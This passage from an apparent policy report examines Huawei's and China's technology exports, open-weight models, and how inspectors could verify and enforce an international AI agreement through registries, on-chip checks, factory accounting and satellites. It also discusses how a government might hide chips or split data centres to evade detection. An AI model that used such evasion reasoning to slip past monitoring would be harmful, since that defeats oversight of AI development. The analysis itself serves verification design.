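Ryads were also expensive, and repairs were slow. Moscow could have cut the price to win influence abroad, but its factories made too few computers even for Soviet users.

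### Satellites with a loan attached

China did better with communications satellites because it sold a complete package. Nigeria asked bidders for its first satellite to bring financing, and most could not. China offered the satellite, the launch, ground stations and training, and its Export-Import Bank lent $200 million towards the price of about $311 million. The satellite was launched in May 2007 and failed 18 months later, and China launched a replacement in 2011.

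Venezuela's first satellite, also Chinese, was launched in 2008 and failed in 2020, more than three years early. Pakistan, Laos, Belarus and Algeria received Chinese-built communications satellites between 2011 and 2017. Bolivia borrowed most of the roughly $300 million cost of its Chinese-built satellite, launched in 2013, from the China Development Bank. It signed the contract after Nigeria's satellite had failed, so a loan and a complete service seem to have mattered more to it than a record free of failures.

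These customers were mostly governments, and several were buying their first communications satellite. Large commercial operators kept buying mainly from American and European manufacturers. American rules kept Western satellites off Chinese rockets, except for European "ITAR-free" ones. This may have encouraged China to sell its satellites and rockets together.

BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, spread far more widely because people could use it alongside GPS. Its ordinary signals are free, and a typical modern phone can receive them as well as those from GPS and the Russian and European systems. Pakistan's armed forces also have access to BeiDou's more precise restricted service, which protects them if Washington interferes with GPS. A country can add this backup cheaply, but buying Chinese AI chips as a backup is harder because engineers have to adapt and maintain software for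 a second platform.

### Huawei's telephone networks

Huawei's telecoms business kept most of its foreign customers despite American pressure, but lost some. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. Britain at first allowed it a limited role, then in July 2020 ordered operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The British government changed course because it doubted that Huawei could still guarantee safe supplies after Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to its chips. Denial therefore hurt Huawei's exports by making it a less dependable supplier.

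But most governments in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia did not follow, and Huawei remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, with about 30% of the market. Its equipment was good and fairly cheap, and Chinese state banks often helped customers pay for it. Changing supplier was also expensive for operators that already used Huawei. The United States Congress has set aside almost $5 billion to help mainly small and rural operators replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

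Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) describes Huawei as using the same approach to sell AI chips, with a small first contract serving as proof of foreign demand. The comparison is useful, but it makes the chips look more competitive than they are. Huawei's base stations competed well with Ericsson's and Nokia's, and operators could fit them into existing networks. Its AI chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best and need different software.

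### What Huawei has tried to sell

Huawei's attempts to sell or rent Ascend chips abroad have produced many reports and few known deliveries:

| Date | Customer or region | Offer | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend chips | Deputy minister announced it, then withdrew the statement |
| 2025–26 | The Gulf and South-East Asia | Quantities not public | More than a year of failed attempts |
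| June 2026 | Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud | Under study, no date |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips | Bid submitted, rival American offer |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Ascend 910C, number unclear | Government evaluating it, nothing signed |
| November 2026 | Overseas cloud customers | Rented Ascend 950s | On sale, no customers named |

Egypt is the best-documented case. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei offered the government 2,008 Ascend chips and that the State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and 600 other chips, some possibly older 910Bs, for two clusters to run them, and promised to finish in 12 months. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), the data centres would serve military, surveillance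 and other government users. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, notes that this would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips.

The training cluster would be small. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 1,408 of them would match about 700 H100s. Even at the efficiency typical of H100s, they would have to train a model for more than 13 months to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Washington was evidently more worried about the precedent than about the cluster itself.

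President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, and China and Egypt agreed to expand cooperation on AI. About a week later, Egypt was planning a $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia, according to Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) treats this as an American victory. However, the data centre was only a plan, and it may not have ended Huawei's chances in Egypt. On 17 September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still named Egypt as a market that Huawei was exploring.

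Malaysia could become a more important customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, writes that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. But the Bloomberg report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, found that Malaysia had not announced a supplier.

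A retracted announcement in Malaysia in May 2025 is a reason for some caution. A deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within about a day, after it had attracted attention in Washington. The trade ministry said the project was not the government's.

### Washington's warning and its counter-offers

The Commerce Department had issued its warning about Ascend chips on 13 May 2025, a few days before the Malaysian announcement. In its press release, the department at first said that using the chips anywhere in the world broke American export controls, but it soon softened this to a warning that using them risked doing so. Its guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

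The legal argument has two steps. First, Huawei needs a licence for these chips under the foreign direct product rule, and the department presumed that it had none. Second, American regulations forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item if they know that producing or supplying it broke the export rules. By publishing the guidance, the department made it harder for buyers to claim that they didn't know.

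This argument is particularly strong for the 910C that Malaysia was considering, since many of those chips contain dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei. It also covers SMIC's chips as long as SMIC uses American tools. If Chinese factories ever stop using American technology altogether, the argument will no longer work, and Washington will have to rely on other threats, such as refusing to sell Nvidia chips to anyone who buys Huawei's.

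China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. The United States could therefore punish a Malaysian company for using Ascend chips, or China could punish it for refusing them on American instructions. The American threat is probably more serious, because Malaysia's data centres depend on Nvidia. Stan points out that no government had yet openly defied the warning.

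Washington has also tried to offer a better alternative. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI packages. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government would help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The offer to Egypt was similar, with Nvidia and AMD making the chips and Microsoft able to provide cloud services.

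Huawei has not matched the quantities of American chips available in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements. The approvals do not show that the chips were delivered, but neither company had much reason to prefer a few thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips.

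This kind of counter-offer can work even if Huawei's product is fairly good, because it removes the buyer's main reason for looking elsewhere. Washington also loses some leverage, because governments now know they may get a better American offer by inviting a Chinese one. That may be part of what Egypt wanted from its tender.

### Scarcity at home and hesitation abroad

Huawei attributes its slow start abroad to a shortage of chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that production fell far short of demand in China and that the company had no plans for a full expansion overseas, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) adds that Xu acknowledged supplying a limited number of foreign customers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, took this to mean that AMD and Nvidia no longer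 had to worry.

The shortage cannot fully explain why Huawei has so few known customers abroad, since the deals it has sought are small. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the 2,008 in the Egyptian deal would be about half a day's production. Even if Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, it would get about 25,000, or six days' production. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many chips as in the Egyptian deal.

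So Huawei could supply a few politically valuable projects if it wanted to, but could not serve a large foreign market. Its difficulty with small sales probably came from buyers' concerns about the American warning, the weaker hardware and the work of moving software to CANN. Chinese companies that switched to Ascends often needed many Huawei engineers on site, and Huawei may find it as hard to spare engineers as chips.

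Price may not help Huawei much either. It won telecoms customers partly by being cheap, but The Straits Times reports that it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. Huawei has more orders than chips, so it has little reason to offer discounts. Chinese state banks could offset the higher price with cheap loans, as they did for satellites, though no such terms have emerged from the known Ascend bids.

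The strongest argument for buying from Huawei is the fear of being cut off from other suppliers. According to ServerNews, Xu conceded that Chinese chips were slower than foreign ones but stressed that their supply was guaranteed. That supply is less certain for foreign customers than for Chinese ones, because foreign customers have to worry that Huawei will serve Chinese companies first and that Washington will punish them for buying. Buying from Huawei would reduce their overall risk only if they could also keep buying from Nvidia.

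The American rule of November 2026 may change that calculation. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and Brazil, among others, so companies there can be less certain of getting Nvidia's products. Malaysia was already considering Huawei. Patrick (2026) reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that Huawei's cloud business in Latin America was considering using Ascend chips there, though its president, Mark Chen, told Patrick that the newest Ascends were still at an early stage even in China.

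Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November, two weeks after the rule came out. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) notes that the company had announced the timetable in September, before the rule came out. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Renting out computing power suits a company with few chips to spare, because it can move capacity between Chinese and foreign customers as demand changes. Renting also lets customers find out whether the chips suit their work before building an Ascend data centre.

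Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain well behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. But if its production grows faster than Chinese demand, Huawei will have more chips to sell abroad and more reason to cut prices. Its exports could then grow quickly, especially to governments that the United States will not supply.

### Chinese models travel without Chinese chips

China's open-weight models have already spread much further than its AI chips. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Making another copy costs almost nothing, so manufacturing capacity does not limit supply.

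Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers adopted major open models at similar rates just after release. American use then levelled off earlier, while Chinese use kept growing. Scientists in the two countries referred to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, as did researchers at American companies. Chinese developers also made heavy use of American open models, so the two countries have not separated in software as they have begun to in chips.

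American patents, by contrast, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA, but hardly ever the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models without disclosing it, because lawyers and customers might object. That is plausible, given how often the same kinds of companies mention these models in research papers. But patents take a long time to appear, so they might lag behind the papers. Companies may also be experimenting with Chinese models without putting them into products.

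Denial may have encouraged China to release models openly. Jin and colleagues argue that open models became more valuable as access to foreign chips and services became less certain, because users can adapt and run them without depending on a foreign supplier. However, Chinese policy had favoured open technology since at least 2015. Companies also had a commercial reason, because free models help latecomers attract developers. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family.

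These models can spread without the rest of a Chinese technology stack. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800s, and foreign users can run them on Nvidia's newer chips, so a popular Chinese model may even increase demand for American hardware. Such models could help Huawei later if developers tune them for its Ascend chips first, as DeepSeek has begun to do, but a user who already owns Nvidia chips gains nothing by switching.

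Open models are a problem for an AI agreement even if no Ascend chips leave China. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and developers can keep improving the model. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the original release on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. An agreement that restricts dangerous models would therefore have to stop developers from publishing the weights. Once the weights are out, controls on chip exports would do little, especially for models small enough to run on a few ordinary machines.

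### More suppliers and more places to check

If Huawei becomes a significant exporter of AI chips, monitoring and enforcing an agreement will require China's consent. The United States and its allies can now do this largely by themselves, because they control most of the supply of advanced chips and can record sales to a third country and threaten to stop them. With two suppliers, a government cut off by one for breaking the agreement could turn to the other. Both Washington and Beijing would have to refuse to sell to it, and each would be tempted to keep selling if it thought the other might.

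Beijing has the means to cooperate. It already licenses exports of rare earths, and on 1 December TechNode reported new Chinese controls on exports of certain robots. China could license AI chip exports in the same way and share the records with other parties. Two suppliers that kept good records would be much easier to deal with than the dozens of companies that can resell chips, but Beijing would have to reveal how many chips Huawei makes and who receives them.

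Exports also give inspectors more places to search. Suppose Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, as Epoch AI thinks it could with Chinese memory alone, and exports a tenth of them in clusters of 5,000. That would create 20 more sites, each able to reach the EU's threshold in about two months at the efficiency typical of H100s. Inspectors would need permission from every host country, which would be harder to get if the clusters served armed forces, as some of Egypt's would. If Huawei instead rented foreigners chips in Chinese data centres, there would be no new host countries, but inspectors would depend on Huawei to say who was using the chips.

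## Could inspectors verify an AI agreement in a country that makes its own chips?

Inspectors could verify much of an AI agreement in a country that makes its own chips, but only if its government let them in. They could count chips at factories, visit data centres and check what the chips were doing. They would not have a foreign supplier's sales records, though, and could not rely on a supplier to build checks into the chips. If the government refused, other countries would have only satellites and intelligence agencies, which can probably find very large data centres but often miss smaller ones. The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on weapons that each had made alone, so verification is possible in a self-reliant country, but no foreign supplier would have the power to insist on it.

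### Sales records and registries

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: checking that known chips follow the rules, bringing new chips under inspection as factories make them, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. A foreign supplier's sales records help with the second and third.

Even those records leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Governments can also see licence applications, so they may know more than Epoch AI.

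Foreigners have no sales records for chips that a country makes itself. Their estimates of China's output in 2025 differed at least fourfold, so inspectors could not use them to tell whether a few per cent of the chips were missing.

A country that makes its own chips may still buy the machines for making them. ASML knows how many lithography machines it has sold to China, which gives an upper limit on how many advanced chips SMIC can print. The limit is only rough, because the same machines also print phone chips, and it will no longer apply if Chinese lithography machines replace ASML's.

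A registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location can substitute for sales records. Chinese manufacturers can fill one in as easily as American manufacturers can. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a registry could be ready in less than a year. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each government would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and would then update its list at least every 90 days. But a registry contains only what chip owners choose to enter, so inspectors need a way to check it.

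### Checks built into the chips

A chip can help prove where it is. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

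This works only if the key stays inside the chip. Anyone with a copy could put it in another device and answer from somewhere else. The manufacturer usually installs the key, so American inspectors checking Huawei's chips would have to trust that Huawei had kept no copies. They would have the same problem with a built-in counter of operations or a function that stopped the chip from doing forbidden work. Ansari warns that a government could have a hidden flaw added at the design stage, which would then be in every chip the factory made.

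*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems facing verification inside chips. But this problem exists whether or not China makes its own chips. Beijing already suspected that Nvidia's H20 contained hidden functions, and Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have the same worry about every Nvidia chip there. When Chinese companies switch to Huawei chips, Washington becomes the side that distrusts the supplier.

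Most of these functions are not ready yet, which also makes the loss smaller. Ansari thinks simple location checks could be available soon, but secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Inspectors therefore need methods that do not rely on either country's chipmakers.

### Counting chips at the factory

The draft treaty on superintelligence would track chips from the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finished servers. This tracking depends on a concentrated supply chain, and China's own supply chain is concentrated too. SMIC makes most of the country's advanced logic dies, and CXMT is its best hope for HBM. Inspectors could therefore cover much of China's production by visiting a few sites, if Beijing allowed it.

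Inspectors would have to count logic dies as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 use other memory, so counting only HBM would miss them.

Factory inspection is fairly close to usable. Ansari reports that it needs some further research but no fundamentally new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new factory construction and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm shutdowns. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

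Hiding part of a known factory's output is more realistic. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material by drawing up a material balance, and chip inspectors could do the same:

opening stock + chips made − chips destroyed − chips shipped = closing stock

If the inspectors count fewer chips than this, some are missing. The calculation works only if the factory has recorded everything it made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Suppose 5% of them, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, never entered the records. If somebody ran them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

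44,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. The draft treaty has the lowest limit, 10^24 operations, which the missing chips would reach in about 16 hours. They would reach another proposal's limit of 10^25 in less than a week. The other two proposals set the limit at 10^27, which would take almost 22 months. These two also limit a cluster's speed, one to 10^19 operations a second and the other to 10^20. The missing chips have a combined peak speed of 4.4 × 10^19, so they would exceed the first speed limit but not the second.

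Inspectors can therefore tolerate a 5% error under some proposals but not others. To stop a hidden 90-day run from reaching 10^24 operations, they could miss no more than about 320 H100-equivalents, or 0.04% of Huawei's annual output.

Verifying how many working chips a factory makes would be extremely hard, because many of the dies it prints do not work. In the earlier illustration, about 79 of the 177 dies on a wafer were good. A factory that reported only 75 would hide 5% of its output, while its reported yield would fall only from 45% to about 42%. Yields vary, and chipmakers keep them secret, so inspectors would struggle to tell a false report from a real drop in yield. They would have to test the rejected dies or watch the factory destroy them. The draft treaty has a similar rule for finished chips, which would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

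### Inside the data centre

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically possible today but politically difficult. Inspectors must be able to recognise the manufacturer's chips, but they do not need its help.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The operator could declare its work, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop the operator from changing its account later. Devices on the cables into and out of a cluster would calculate hashes of all the data that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. An inspector could later pick some of the hashes and demand the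 matching data, which a secure facility would check.

Neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other. The device did not exist when Cankaya and colleagues described it in June 2026, but they expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

Repeating the work is useful only if an honest operator's results come out the same the second time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that an inspector can reproduce the results of modern software for running models down to the last bit, given certain details of how the operator ran it. DeepSeek's work on V4 showed that training can be repeatable too.

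Domestic chips pose a practical problem because inspectors may need the same type of chip to reproduce the operator's results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on hardware the inspectors trust, but the results would then often match only approximately. Simulating the chip in software would cost roughly 10,000 times as much as using a real one. The inspectors could buy Ascend chips from Huawei, but Washington would have to exempt them from its warning against using those chips.

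Power meters are simpler and work with any chip, but they provide less information. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle power, any of which can change how much work the chips do per unit of electricity. A meter also cannot be used to confirm that the declared work took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing into a chip for more detailed evidence. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200, and inspectors would probably need similar measurements from Ascend chips before they could use the method in China.

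Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during ordinary training. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, so customers would have to split each one into smaller groups. The safeguard is also weakening, because researchers are finding ways to train models with much less communication.

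In principle, an operator could prove mathematically that it had run a declared computation, without anyone needing to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such proofs still take a great deal of computation. Baker and colleagues think an operator could probably get around most technical checks until engineers have built and tested much better versions. For now, inspectors would have to rely heavily on being on site.

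### What outsiders can see without permission

Inspectors can look for data centres by satellite without anyone's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd beside a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

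The 44,000 missing H100-equivalents would need at least 44 megawatts, so a satellite would probably spot them if they were all in one place. But their owner could split them among five sites, each just below the 10-megawatt limit. Training one model across five sites is difficult, though Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger, but a government could connect its sites with much better cables. Chinese chips may use more electricity than H100s for the same work, which would make the sites easier to find.

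A government trying to hide a data centre can also disguise it or put it underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are then impossible to rule out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Even when satellite images reveal a site, they cannot show what kind of chips are inside. Electricity records would help narrow the search, but the country's own government and power companies hold them.

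People who work on AI projects might also reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors can interview staff and set up a whistleblower programme if the government agrees, and foreign intelligence agencies can look for sources if it doesn't. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

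How well this would work in China is unclear. A government could give secret work to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems are reducing the number of people such work requires. Outsiders also cannot count on voluntary disclosure, since China kept its newest large supercomputers off the TOP500 list for years.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Depends on a foreign supplier? | Needs the country's consent? | Maturity |
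|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and licence records | Yes | No | In use |
| Chip registry | No | Yes | Possible within a year |
| Location checks and other functions built into chips | Yes, unless inspectors trust the home manufacturer | Yes | Simple location checks possible soon; secure counters need years of work |
| Factory monitoring | No | Yes | Needs some further research |
| Data-centre inspection | No | Yes | Ready |
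| Workload checks by outside devices or repetition | No | Yes | Research stage |
| Satellite images | No | No | In use; reliable above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | No | Yes | Ready for rough detection |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | No | Yes | Ready; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | No | No | In use; effectiveness unclear |

### Reactors and missiles

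Nuclear energy offers the best support for the claim that a country with a separate supply chain escapes verification. Supplier countries made inspections a condition of selling reactors and fuel. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted inspectors at the power reactors it had bought from the United States and Canada, but for decades kept them out of most of the reactors it built itself.

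Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would apply the same bargain to chips, so that only countries with certified safeguards could import advanced ones. Belfield argues that suppliers have an even stronger position in chips than in nuclear goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The bargain could work well for countries with no prospect of making AI chips, but the more of its own chips China makes, the less reason the bargain gives it to accept inspectors.

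But most countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, including what they produce themselves. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras. India's home-built reactors went uninspected because India had not agreed to inspection, not because of the technology inside them.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further, because neither had supplied the other with missiles. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles and allowed 13 years of inspections at sites that had made them. Inspectors were stationed continuously outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory was still assembling a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. The inspectors could not go inside, but they could weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them.

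The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads. The two sides agreed on how many warheads each type of missile would count as carrying, so they did not have to look inside every missile. They also exchanged the locations of their weapons, shared data from missile tests, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

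An AI agreement could copy the counting rule by, for instance, treating every Ascend 950 as half an H100. Inspectors would then need to know how many of the chips exist but not how SMIC makes them, which China prefers to keep secret.

Checking what leaves the factory would be much harder for chips than for missiles. A missile fills a large vehicle. The 44,000 missing H100-equivalents would need about 176,000 Ascend 950 logic dies, which would have a combined volume of roughly 55 litres and, without protective trays, would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors would have to work inside the factory, which the missile treaty did not allow, and follow the dies through packaging and assembly.

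The missile treaties nevertheless show that rivals can agree to inspections without depending on each other for supplies. Moscow accepted inspectors partly because it could send its own to American sites. China would have a similar reason to agree. Nvidia sells far more AI computing power than Huawei makes, and Beijing would like to know what American companies are doing with it. In return, Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

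Even with China's consent, inspectors who arrived late would be at a disadvantage. A material balance starts with an opening stock, and inspectors would have only China's own records of the chips it had made before they came. Each year without inspections adds to the number of chips they would have to take on trust.

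## Would enforcing an AI agreement by denial work or backfire?

Denial could work as a penalty against countries that cannot make AI chips, but it is a weak way to hold China to an agreement and is getting weaker. Losing American computing power still hurts China, so the threat has some force today. But a treaty that relies on this threat gives Beijing another reason to make its own chips, and the threat weakens as China makes more of them. Negotiators could limit the damage by narrowing the penalty and making it easy to reverse, but the American and Chinese governments did not discuss such terms in any reported talks in 2026.

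### Containment and penalties

Open-ended containment tries to keep a rival behind no matter what the rival does. Most American chip controls since 2022 work this way. China cannot gain access to EUV machines by passing a safety inspection, for example.

Denial as a treaty penalty is conditional, because it begins only after a breach. The parties announce in advance what counts as a breach and what the penalty will be, and they lift the penalty when the offender complies. If they did not lift it, a country that had already lost its supplies would gain nothing by complying.

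Recent American policy has included some conditions, but the licences for Nvidia's H200 depend on who the buyer is and how many chips American customers get, not on how the Chinese government regulates AI. The November 2026 rule on renting chips took effect three days after its release.

### Who decides, what stops and how it resumes

One such proposal is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, but could reconsider if the country later complied. Belfield would introduce this in stages, starting with a chip registry and withholding chips only in the last stage. By then, the chips might also need regular electronic approval from outside, without which they would slow down or stop.

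The agreement would need active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the critical suppliers are. Belfield expects China would probably not belong to the agency. So for China, the proposal is closer to an offer to relax existing controls than a penalty for breaking a treaty it has signed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead puts the United States and China jointly in charge as the first two members of an Executive Council. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

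The draft treaty also uses chips as a reward for joining. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to outsiders. They would be more cautious about selling chip-making tools, even to other members, because a country could join, build factories with imported tools, and then leave. Chips are useful for only a few years, but the factories would let the country make chips for many years. For the same reason, the council could cap how many AI chips countries make each year.

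The draft is clearer about ending military action than about ending trade penalties. A country that takes protective action must state publicly what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended. The article on disputes has no similar rule for lifting sanctions or returning hardware. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. China seems unlikely to dismantle its own factories in order to leave.

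Ansari reviews another proposal, the Global Compute Pause Button, which would build the penalty into the chip by making it stop working after a set number of operations. Nobody has yet built such a mechanism to the standard a treaty would need.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from a bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it later. Here Washington and Beijing each have good reason to doubt the other. Washington would have to promise to cut China off only for breaking the AI agreement, and never over Taiwan or a trade dispute. Beijing would have to remain dependent enough for the penalty to hurt.

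MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Beijing would rather accept worse chips for a while than depend permanently on the United States, which could exploit that dependence at any time. A treaty could reduce this fear if it reliably ruled out cut-offs for reasons unrelated to the treaty. If it merely added another reason for a cut-off, companies would buy even more at home.

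A simple example shows how quickly a penalty can weaken. Suppose a country obtains 100 units of new computing power a year, 70 of them from abroad. Worried about the treaty, it shifts steadily to domestic suppliers, and after four years only 40 units come from abroad. If inspectors catch it cheating, which they have a 50% chance of doing, it loses a year of foreign supplies. Cheating is worth as much to the country as 30 units of computing power, and for simplicity, suppose it gets that benefit even if it is caught later.

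| Years after signing | Units from abroad | Units made at home | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 27.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 23.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

The country has reason to keep the treaty at first. After about 16 months, foreign supplies have fallen to 60 units, and the expected loss from cheating equals the gain. From then on, the country would do better to cheat, even though the treaty and the inspectors have not changed.

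To deter cheating at the start, inspectors need a better than 43% chance of catching it (30/70). By the fourth year they need a better than 75% chance (30/40). That would probably be harder to achieve, because the country would by then make twice as many chips at home, and foreign suppliers have no records of those. If the chance of detection fell to 40%, the expected loss in the fourth year would be only 16 units.

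Negotiators could lengthen the penalty to make up for this. Losing 40 units a year for 21 months adds up to 70 units, the same as losing 70 in one year. But the country could use those months to expand its own production, so the real loss would be smaller.

The example treats all computing power as equally useful. If only foreign chips can train the best models, losing 40 units might hurt much more than the example implies. On the other hand, the example assumes the country's total supply stays the same. If the total doubled in four years, home factories would make 120 units, more than the country got from all sources at the start.

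A country already denied chips is even harder to threaten. If it gets only 10 units from abroad, its expected loss from cheating is 5. The supplier would have to resume sales before a new cut-off could do much harm.

China's recent shift has been at least as fast as the one in the example. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025 and passed half in 2026. These figures count chips, which is only a rough guide to computing power, and leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

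### What denial has going for it

The best argument for denial is that China still has a lot to lose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Huawei's expected chip output for the year has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Belfield also expects any stockpile of chips to become outdated quickly.

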